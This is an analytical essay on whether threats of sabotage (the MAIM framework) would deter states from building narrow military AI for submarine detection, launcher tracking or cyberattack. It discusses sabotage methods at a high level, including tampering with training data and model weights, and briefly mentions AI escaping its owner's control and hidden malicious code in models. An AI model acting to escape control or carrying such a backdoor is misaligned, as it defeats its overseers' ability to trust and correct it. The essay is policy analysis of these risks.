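# Preventive sabotage and deterrence against rivals' superhuman narrow AI projects

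## What preventive sabotage, deterrence and narrow AI programs are

Preventive sabotage is the deliberate damaging of a rival state's project before it produces a weapon or another capability the saboteur fears. The sabotage can be secret or open. Stuxnet, a computer worm, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear enrichment program, and no government claimed responsibility at the time. In 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, and Israel publicly acknowledged the attack.

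Some strategists expect states to treat artificial intelligence (AI) projects in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals hold back from bids for AI dominance because each expects the others to sabotage any attempt. The paper is concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much military AI is far less ambitious and is built for one job, such as finding submarines. It is not obvious that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from building such a system.

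### Prevention and preemption

A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an attack that the attacker believes the enemy is about to launch. The usual textbook case is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, while Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival that is not about to attack from gaining a capability later. Israel's attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor was preventive because Israel feared the bomb that Iraq might one day make with the reactor's help, not an imminent nuclear strike.

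A preemptive attacker believes that the enemy has already decided on war, so its only choice is whether to strike first or be struck first. A preventive attacker acts on a guess about the future and could still wait. This difference is a large part of why prevention is much more controversial than preemption.

Sabotage of an AI system still in training is nearly always preventive, since an unfinished system cannot take part in an attack. Once the system works, sabotage can be either preventive or preemptive. Suppose a state has a working AI system for finding submarines and, during a crisis, starts moving its own attack submarines toward the rival submarines it has found. A cyberattack on the system's data links at that point would be preemptive, though the same cyberattack a year earlier would have been preventive.

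### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means persuading another party in advance not to do something it might otherwise do. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) credits Glenn Snyder with distinguishing two kinds in 1960. Deterrence by denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail. A coastal state that protects its beaches with mines and anti-ship missiles deters by denial, because an admiral planning a landing would expect to lose the ships without taking the beach. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure. For example, a nuclear-armed state that could not stop an invader's tanks at the border may still threaten to destroy the invader's cities.

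Many theorists think denial the more reliable of the two. As Rushby reports, Lawrence Freedman's reason is that a defender who has to carry out a threat of denial gains control of the situation, whereas one who punishes must go on coercing. There is also a matter of visibility. An enemy can count missiles on a beach, but it has to guess whether a government would really burn a city and invite the reply. (Not everyone agrees. Bryan Clark and Dan Patt find the idea of denial vague, and they doubt that it works against aggression that stays below the level of open war.)

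Threatened sabotage is mostly deterrence by denial, because a government that expects someone to corrupt its training data or wreck its data center expects to spend the money and get no working system. Unusually for denial, though, the means is itself an attack. Missiles defending a beach can sit in plain view and harm no one who stays away. A government that has hacked into a rival's computers can hardly reveal its access, which works only while the rival doesn't know about it, and using that access is a hostile act against a state that may not have attacked anyone. The usual reasons for trusting denial therefore apply only in part. MAIM also includes some punishment, since the most severe steps that Hendrycks and colleagues list include threats against assets unrelated to AI.

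### Why a second-strike force keeps the peace

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that weapons an enemy can destroy on the ground deter very little: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He was responding to many statesmen and scholars of the 1950s who believed that nuclear war had become irrational as soon as both sides had the bomb. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to restrain a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the ten aircraft were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving was about one in a million.

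Survival is one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter lists for a retaliatory force. The force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. The attacker can study all six and exploit the one the defender is least able to clear. President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), set the same standard for American forces, requiring that enough of them survive a first strike and get through to inflict unacceptable loss.

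When two rivals both meet that standard, neither gains by striking first. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said in an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a first strike would then be suicidal. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) defines *strategic stability*, in the narrow sense, as this absence of any incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear strike. A government that knows its weapons will survive can also wait to find out whether a radar warning is false, while one that expects to lose them has a reason to launch early.

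A disarming strike needs a very high chance of success against each target. Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 35 percent chance of sinking all ten (0.9^10). To raise that to 90 percent, it would need about a 99 percent chance against each submarine, and one survivor can destroy many cities. But the outcomes may not be independent. Submarines of one class sound much alike, so a method that detects one may well detect the rest, which would bring the chance of sinking all ten closer to the chance of sinking one. This is why a breakthrough in detection worries planners more than a steady improvement in torpedoes would.

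Submarines survive by hiding. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes them as small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean and sunk hundreds of feet down. According to *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026), a submarine is usually close to defenseless once an enemy knows where it is, so avoiding detection is the captain's first priority. Land-based missiles on trucks survive by moving, while those in fixed silos cannot hide but can be launched before an incoming warhead arrives. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike is nearly impossible at present because no attacker knows where all the launchers and submarines are, and none has missiles precise and fast enough to hit the silos in time. Finding the launchers and submarines is an unsolved search problem, and specialized AI is often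 good at searching noisy data for faint patterns.

### What makes a program narrow

A narrow AI program is a state-backed project to build AI for one military or intelligence task. The AI is trained mostly on data from that task, such as sonar recordings, whereas a general chatbot learns from much of the written internet. The program includes the sensors, staff and computers as well as the software.

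*Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks, which excels there but cannot transfer what it has learned, and lists "weak AI" as an older name for it. The older name is misleading because the range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale on which a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" above 90 percent, "virtuoso" above 99 percent, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, ranks as superhuman at Go and less than competent at anything else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the examples of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape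 of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists do. A system that finds submarines would be just as dangerous to them if it could not write a sentence.

The boundary between narrow and general programs is less clear than these examples suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a trend toward generalist systems, and a state might well build its submarine-finder by training a general model further on sonar data. The program would then be narrow because of the work the state has set it up to do, not because of the model's architecture. The state could also widen such a program later, and a rival may find that hard to rule out.

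Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons guidance, and find that a criticism of one type of system often fails to apply to another. Claims about sabotage should be specific for the same reason, since a method that works against a program that depends on satellites may have no effect on one that depends on a few hundred programmers.

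### Three test cases

The three hypothetical programs below are superhuman, meaning that each does its task better than the best human experts or teams. The table lists what each would plausibly need.

| | A: finds missile submarines | B: tracks mobile missile launchers | C: finds and exploits software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Recordings of submarines and of empty ocean; satellite images of seas and naval bases | Labeled images of launchers, decoys and ordinary trucks, in all seasons | Software code, records of past flaws, replicas of target networks |
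| Computing | Modest for training; steady processing of sensor feeds | Larger, since new images arrive all day | Large, both for training and for running many copies |
| Experts | Sonar analysts, oceanographers | Imagery analysts, specialists in the rival's missile forces | Security researchers |
| Sensors | Underwater microphones on the seabed, ships and drones; satellites | Optical and radar satellites, drones | None beyond access to networks |
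| Weapons to act on the output | Attack submarines or aircraft close to every target | Fast, accurate missiles with targets that can change late | None: the output is the weapon |

Program A looks for the faint traces a submarine leaves. These include noise, and researchers have also proposed looking for electromagnetic, thermal and chemical signs of its passage and for neutrinos from its reactor. The system would learn what the empty ocean looks and sounds like, flag departures from it, and combine many weak signals into a map of where a submarine probably is. Existing products already do some of this merging. Wood and colleagues describe one, made by the software company Palantir, that combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with the identification signals that ships broadcast. Training data would be a problem, because a state has many recordings of its own submarines but few of its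 rival's.

With a map that stayed accurate, A's owner could shadow a rival's boats in peacetime and let the rival know it, or sink them at the start of a war. Sinking them would take more than the map, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the steps that follow detection. The chance to fix a submarine's position may be brief, so a delay in passing on data can let the boat escape. A ship or aircraft with suitable weapons must already be close by. The attacker also has to complete these steps against every boat at nearly the same moment, or the survivors will take countermeasures and the war may escalate. How far AI could make the oceans transparent is still disputed.

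Program B would track mobile missile launchers, which are heavy trucks that leave their bases in a crisis and keep moving. It would compare each new satellite image of roads and forests with the last one, distinguish launchers from decoys and timber lorries, and predict where each launcher will be next. Locating a launcher once is of little use, because a truck that drives at 40 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometers half an hour later, which is roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. A circle of that radius covers more than 1,200 square kilometers, and although roads and terrain shrink the search area, they don't reveal the truck's exact location. B would therefore have to track its targets almost continuously and send updated positions to missiles that can use them. Its owner could then aim at a large part of a rival's land-based deterrent. With little alteration,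 the owner could also use B to follow supply convoys and artillery in an ordinary war.

How useful A or B would be depends on the opponent. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so A alone could disarm it. To disarm Russia, which has missiles on submarines, on trucks and in silos, an attacker would need both A and B, plus a way to counter the silos.

Program C would attack using only software. Without human help, it would read a piece of software or probe a running one, find a flaw unknown to its maker, write code to exploit it, and work its way through the network behind it. AI systems already do parts of this. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that power grids and water systems would be hard to defend because much of their software goes unpatched for years or even decades. This happens because the system cannot be switched off, the developer has gone out of business, or other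 equipment works only with the old version. In one of their examples, hacked thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace.

C's owner could use it to spy, to damage a rival's infrastructure, or to find and repair flaws in its own networks before anyone else found them. A government could also use C, but not A or B, to sabotage other governments' AI projects. C would be an excellent tool for this because many of the attacks states would use to enforce MAIM are cyberattacks. A rival might want to destroy C for that reason alone.

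In arguing for MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of advantage that AI might give a state. A "strategic monopoly" upends the nuclear balance. Their examples include making the ocean transparent and locating all mobile launchers, which A and B would achieve if they fully succeeded. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue others while their nuclear deterrents stay intact, and the examples include a cyberweapon much like C. But C might also belong in the first category, because a system that breaks into networks might reach those that carry the order to retaliate, and getting that order through is the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

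But A, B and C all differ from the project that states would threaten under this proposal, which is an attempt to build superintelligence. Superintelligence would speed up all future military innovation at once, and trying to build it would fill enormous data centers that satellites can easily see. A and B each do one job, which is useful only to an owner with the weapons to exploit it. C could run on computers that also serve banks and hospitals. Would a threat designed against superintelligence also work against A, B and C?

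## The case for deterring dangerous AI programs with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did not set out to answer that question, but their paper supports both a yes and a no. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data. MAIM is partly their prediction that a powerful state will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate it, whether or not anyone has made sabotage a policy. It is also their advice on how to keep such sabotage, and the threat of it, from leading to war.

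### Why they call it the default condition

A state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state. If it keeps control, it could use the system against the others, who have no way to ensure that it won't. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would fear for their survival in either case and would try to disable the project before it was finished. A promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes would not help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be reassured by such a promise from the United States.

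That essay, a reply to critics of the original paper, also explains why the means of sabotage already exist. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly against a well-resourced government. The best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take a long time and slow it down relative to its competitors. Governments would not need unusual foresight, because their intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. MAIM is the "default" in the sense that it can begin without a treaty.

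This is an inference from motives and means, and Stuxnet, the precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, hit a nuclear program. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the American research organization RAND, gives the inference some formal support. Root models the race between the United States and China toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both sides to sabotage each other.

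That result is for a game played once, and players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation. Also, in Root's equilibrium both states sabotage each other, whereas MAIM's supporters hope for one in which neither has to, because deterrence keeps both from making a bid for dominance. So the model supports the claim that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects, but gives much less support to the claim that fear of attack would make them hold back.

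### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an AI project, which they call "maiming attacks", in an order of rising severity:

1. *Espionage.* Intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building, where the computers are and who works on it.
2. *Covert sabotage.* Insiders, some of them blackmailed, tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, the numbers in which a trained system stores what it has learned. Hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished system disappoints.
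3. *Overt cyberattacks.* Attackers disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant, and accept that the victim will notice.
4. *Physical attacks on data centers.* Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders would consider this if everything else failed, though they think it probably unnecessary.
5. *Wider hostilities.* A state threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI, or moves up the ladders that already exist for conventional and nuclear conflict.

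The order is supposed to let a state use the mildest step that works while reminding its rival that harsher ones remain. Much of the paper's case for optimism depends on the second step. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so a saboteur can make an attack look like an ordinary fault and stop a project with little damage to diplomatic relations. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects so that they have less need for missiles.

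### Measures to keep the standoff stable

If sabotage cuts power to a country's largest data center during a crisis, its government may think a war has started. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid such mistakes by having each side tell the other beforehand which projects it would sabotage and what steps it would take, so that the victim of a limited attack could recognize it as limited. Hendrycks and Khoja also propose regular talks in which governments would clarify their red lines and revise them as the technology changes.

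A second measure is to build large AI data centers far from cities, so that fewer people would die if someone attacked one. The superpowers put many of their missile silos in remote areas for a similar reason. Remote sites would help less with Program C, the network-breaking system, because it could run on rented commercial computers close to a city.

Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs a consumer chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. They compare the idea with the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations. They also suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project kept to its declared limits, whereas a human inspector would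 learn the rival's secrets.

As a fourth measure, Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. If a project could not be sabotaged, a rival could stop it only by going to war, and would have a reason to attack before the defenses were complete. They also think a state that hardened its project and refused all talks would reveal its hostile intentions.

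This rule would suit a narrow military program poorly. Navies kept sonar recordings on guarded, isolated networks long before they had any AI to train on them, so those precautions would be weak evidence of a bid for dominance. But they would make Program A, the submarine-finder, harder to sabotage than the commercial laboratories that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. To comply with the rule, a navy would have to expose secrets that it had good reason to keep even without Program A.

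### The superweapons and what they imply for narrow programs

Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "superweapon" for a technology that would give one state an overwhelming military advantage. Their examples under strategic monopoly include a transparent ocean, the tracking of mobile launchers, and a missile defense good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. All three look like narrow tasks, and they would reinforce one another. A defense that intercepts 90 percent of warheads would let through about 100 out of 1,000, but only about one out of ten. A state might therefore fear a rival that had fairly good versions of all three, even though it could tolerate any one of them alone.

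Under subnuclear dominance, they list cyberweapons that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a country's critical infrastructure, along with advanced drones and devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. There is less reason to assume that the cyberweapons would be that powerful. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that cyberattacks have imposed serious costs but have never broadly disabled an adversary's society, even during the war in Ukraine. It also treats cyber conflict as the field in which an AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. C might do what human hackers have not managed, but past attacks are little guide to whether it would.

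Since these weapons appear in the paper as reasons to fear superintelligence, someone could argue that states should threaten a narrow program that would produce one of them. The argument can be put like this:

1. A state will try to disable a rival's AI project if it expects the project to destroy its ability to retaliate.
2. A fully successful submarine-finder or launcher-tracker could destroy some states' ability to retaliate.
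3. To a state whose submarines have been found, it makes no difference whether the system that found them can do anything else.
4. So some states will try to disable narrow programs of this kind, and can threaten to do so in advance.

The third premise does most of the work, and I find no good reason to reject it.

 

Britain's entire nuclear deterrent is on submarines, so an AI that could only find submarines would endanger it as much as a superintelligence that could find them and do much else. Hendrycks and colleagues also define MAIM in terms of a bid for "unilateral AI dominance" and refer to "destabilizing" projects, and neither phrase requires the AI to be general. A narrow program might also finish sooner, in which case a government that waited for superintelligence before acting would be too late.

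The best textual evidence against extending the case for sabotage from superintelligence to narrow AI is Hendrycks and Khoja's account of what makes superintelligence special. They write that the ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else is "more important than any specific superweapon", such as missile defenses or cyberweapons. They also contrast superintelligence with the many older military asymmetries that were "costly but bearable".

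The remark presumably rests on the idea that a state could adapt to many narrow systems but might be unable to adapt to a superintelligence. A state whose submarines have become easier to find can build quieter ones, jam the sensors that look for them, or put more of its missiles on trucks. The sole owner of a superintelligence might soon develop a new weapon to defeat each of these countermeasures. If rivals would risk an attack because they fear being unable to adapt, the first premise is false of many narrow programs, since a state that expects to adapt has less reason to strike.

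The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues offer as an example is also a poor fit. They chose intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A and B do no AI research. C writes software and might be turned to such research, but breaking into networks does not require it. Recursion also carries the danger that its owner will lose control of the result, which is half of the original dilemma and a reason for even allies to worry. A submarine-finder that goes wrong mostly gives its owner false positions. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise reads the original forecast as one about AI that exceeds human abilities in all strategically important domains.

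Recursion may no longer be far off. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 claiming that those companies were close to fully automating their research. If the signatories are right, the red line that MAIM's supporters chose could soon matter in practice, but nobody has proposed an equivalent red line for submarine detection.

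Whether a state can tolerate a rival's narrow advantage depends largely on how much time it has to respond. A new class of missile submarine takes more than a decade to design and build. If A became reliable within three years, Britain could not replace its fleet in time, and the prospect of eventual countermeasures would do little to reassure it. Russia would have longer to respond because it also has missiles on trucks and in silos. So the extension is most convincing where a narrow program would remove a state's deterrent before that state could adapt. It is much weaker for C, unless C could reach the networks that carry the order to retaliate.

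Even then, the argument from effects shows only that a rival would want to stop the program, not that it could. The original case for MAIM also relied on enormous data centers and careless corporate security, and a narrow program may have neither.

### Replies to the critics

Several critics have compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found it lacking. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt, among other things, that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor attribution, because a state practicing it sabotages a dangerous project before its owner can use it, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to retaliate after an attack. They compare this sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development and call it preemption, though by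 the usual distinction it is prevention. Since the saboteur acts first, it doesn't need anything like a second-strike force for this purpose.

Their answer on attribution follows from the same point. A government that expects someone to ruin its project has a reason not to start, even if it would never learn who did it. That is correct, but Hendrycks and Khoja also expect states to send messages through sabotage, using "escalating interventions" to show that they are increasingly uncomfortable and ready to go further. A government won't receive that message if its training run seems to have failed by itself, so hidden sabotage delays the project without warning anyone. A government that does recognize the sabotage will look for a culprit and may blame the wrong one. The problem would be worse for A, because its builders have few recordings of enemy submarines and could attribute poor performance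 to that shortage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a specific red line. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if those projections proved wrong.

The second answer is that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also restrain people despite relying on vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a line can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example.

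The comparison with the power grid has limits. Rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, such as the damage to their own trade. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, so both sides would know that something close to the line had happened, even if they disagreed about where the line was. But a rival would be unsure whether a navy's submarine-finder had improved from useful to superhuman, because the change would happen in secret on the navy's computers. The navy would also be unsure what the rival forbids, because the line is ambiguous.

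Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different difficulty. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses the project too, so why not try? A small calculation shows how much force this has. Let *V* be the value of a working system to its builder, *K* the cost of the attempt, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. If nothing else can go wrong and the builder fears no further punishment, the attempt pays whenever

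(1 − *s*)*V* > *K*.

Unlike giving up, trying to build the system costs *K*. If the system would be worth 20 times that cost, sabotage must succeed more than 95 percent of the time to make the attempt a bad bet. Superintelligence could be worth far more than 20 times its cost to a state seeking dominance. A narrow program might also be worth many times its cost, because a navy that already owns the microphones and attack submarines pays little extra for the software.

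Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would have less left for research. In the calculation, doubling the cost of the attempt lowers the required success rate from 95 to 90 percent, which helps but does not make deterrence easy. They also expect the threat to push a determined rival away from the riskiest methods, above all recursion, and toward slower ones. That benefit would mostly disappear for A and B, because the deterring state fears the finished capability, and a safer method of building it would change little.

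Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats are self-defense, because the pursuit of total dominance is the coercive act and could itself count as an act of war. They admit that few people see it that way yet, but expect norms to change as officials understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that many complaints about MAIM are complaints about the AI race itself. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make states attack too early with or without MAIM, and a country such as Russia might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models.

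### Stokes's proposal for a Chinese breakthrough

In August 2026 the idea of attacking a rival's AI project reached a wider public. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. He assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not forecast whether or when it will arrive. He considers what the United States and China would do in four phases: while both pursue AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do. He warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI emerges.

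One of his nine recommendations is that the United States "conduct a scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and opening diplomatic channels with China. RAND already runs exercises with a similar format that simulate a meeting of senior American national security officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis.

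Stokes's options resemble the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In passages that appear in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he discusses sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. At an online event after publication, he said that American agencies, including the Defense Department, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He is asking the government to study an attack that might become necessary under specified conditions, rather than to carry one out now.

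This also differs from the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, in which both sides know the thresholds and accept that each can sabotage the other. An American exercise could prepare Washington to act without telling Beijing what would trigger American action. Stokes asks how the United States should respond to a Chinese lead, but does not give China a corresponding right to respond to an American one.

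Much of the reaction ignored his conditions. Wilkins (2026) put the most extreme option in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the American watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers for what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would then be entitled to bomb American data centers.

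MAIM's supporters already accept the symmetry in that last question, since the scheme lets each side threaten the other. Hartung objects to prevention itself, so a more even-handed version of the plan would not answer his objection. The reactions are only a handful of public statements, one from a government-controlled outlet, but they suggest that the change in norms Hendrycks and Khoja rely on is still incomplete. If threatening sabotage to stop AGI provokes this response, threatening it over one navy's system for finding submarines would probably be even harder to justify publicly.

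Stokes's proposal does not cover narrow systems. He defines AGI by human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, distinguishes it from "useful but less capable AI systems", and limits his recommendation on intervention to China's development of AGI. Part of his analysis could still help someone extend the proposal to narrow systems. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at an acceptable cost. Finding submarines is such a task, and a navy with A and enough attack submarines would already have done much of that work. An exercise that followed his recommendation as written would still begin with a Chinese AGI, so the players would never have to decide what to do about A.

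## The case that the threat would not deter

Several critics agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a government would want to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but doubt that threatening sabotage would make the rival hold back. The rival might go ahead anyway if it expected to avoid the sabotage, or if it thought the worst that could happen was losing what it had gained from the project.

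The most systematic criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and argues that MAIM fails several of them. MIRI notes that each essay in the series represents only its author's views. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, credit the analysis to David Abecassis, the critic who thinks an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks.

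### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis draws on the strategist Michael Mazarr's work on deterrence. In his list, a threat deters when:

1. the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the red line;
3. it can communicate the red line clearly;
4. the rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat;
5. the rival believes that it is willing to;
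6. the threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain;
7. the rival responds to costs and benefits.

His example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China cannot invade without launching a large attack, and satellites would show the ships assembling, so the first two conditions are easy to meet. The United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight, but the line China must not cross is obvious. Most of the remaining doubt is about American will and how much loss Beijing would accept to take the island.

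Abecassis thinks red lines are MAIM's weakest point. Fully automated AI research, the line Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, is close to the last step before the danger, so a rival that waited for it would have almost no margin for error. An earlier line would have to forbid abilities that ordinary products share, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers themselves can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less. A finished model can also improve further with extra training or better tools. The builder could also use salami slicing, advancing in steps too small to justify an attack.

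Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors, but a state needs inspectors to find out whether a rival has crossed the line that triggers sabotage. The state could avoid this problem by threatening assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which Abecassis compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a gentler solution, in which deterrence starts with what each state can see and do by itself and develops into agreed verification. This doesn't depend on recursion, so it can still be used for narrow programs, but a state may be able to see very little at the start if the program is a navy's secret software.

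### Why delay may not be enough

A threat of denial deters only if the builder expects the project to fail, and Abecassis expects sabotage mostly to delay it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could restore the last copy they saved before it. Malicious code that destroys hardware would have to reach chips of different makes in buildings run by different companies, and the operators could cut the power before it spread. Even Stuxnet, he notes, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. It would also be hard to hit every site with missiles, and a government that fired them couldn't plausibly deny it.

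Abecassis also reports on tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments during a race to superintelligence. The players often sabotaged and slowed each other's projects, but he had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development in any game. This evidence is weak because the sample is small, as he admits, and because the damage a strike does in a game depends on what the designers or referees assume.

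If sabotage only causes delay, a state that wants to deter a determined rival has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI. That is a threat of punishment, and it carries a higher risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher add that repeated sabotage may stop working, because each attack uses up a method while the victim improves its defenses.

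Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop a project. Delaney also sets a lower bar than Abecassis does. In his forecast of whether MAIM will happen, Chinese attacks need only delay American AI development by six months to count. The forecast has three steps: China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, China attacks American AI projects, and the United States backs down. He personally estimates the probabilities of these steps at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the steps before it, which gives about 25 percent for all three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

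A six-month delay could matter a great deal if AI systems were about to start designing their successors, because a rival might use the time to catch up before a small lead became an enormous one. A navy that needs more than a decade to replace its submarines would gain much less from one. Suppose Program A, the submarine-finder, would be ready in three years and the rival could have quieter boats at sea in ten. Program A's owner would expect seven years of advantage. A six-month delay would remove about 7 percent of that period and a two-year delay about 29 percent, so the project would still be worthwhile unless it had been only marginally so without the delay.

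The rival might carry out the sabotage anyway, since two more years to build quieter submarines may be worth having. Sabotage would then make sense as a preventive measure even though the threat of it had deterred nobody, but MAIM's supporters need the threat itself to deter.

Sabotage could do more harm than these figures indicate if it destroyed the owner's trust in A. Delaney points out that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, and so make the United States afraid to use the model for sensitive work. An admiral who plans to sink ten missile submarines at once has to trust A almost completely, so a believable rumor of tampering could be enough to prevent a first strike. The rumor would do less to stop the navy from building A, which would still be useful for hunting ordinary submarines in a war.

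### Saboteurs can be deterred too

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and judge that MAIM clearly lacks four: an obvious red line, visible attacks, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja object to using nuclear deterrence as the standard. But Wildeford and Delaney's strongest point is that sabotage is itself a hostile act, so the victim can try to deter it. That point doesn't depend on the nuclear comparison.

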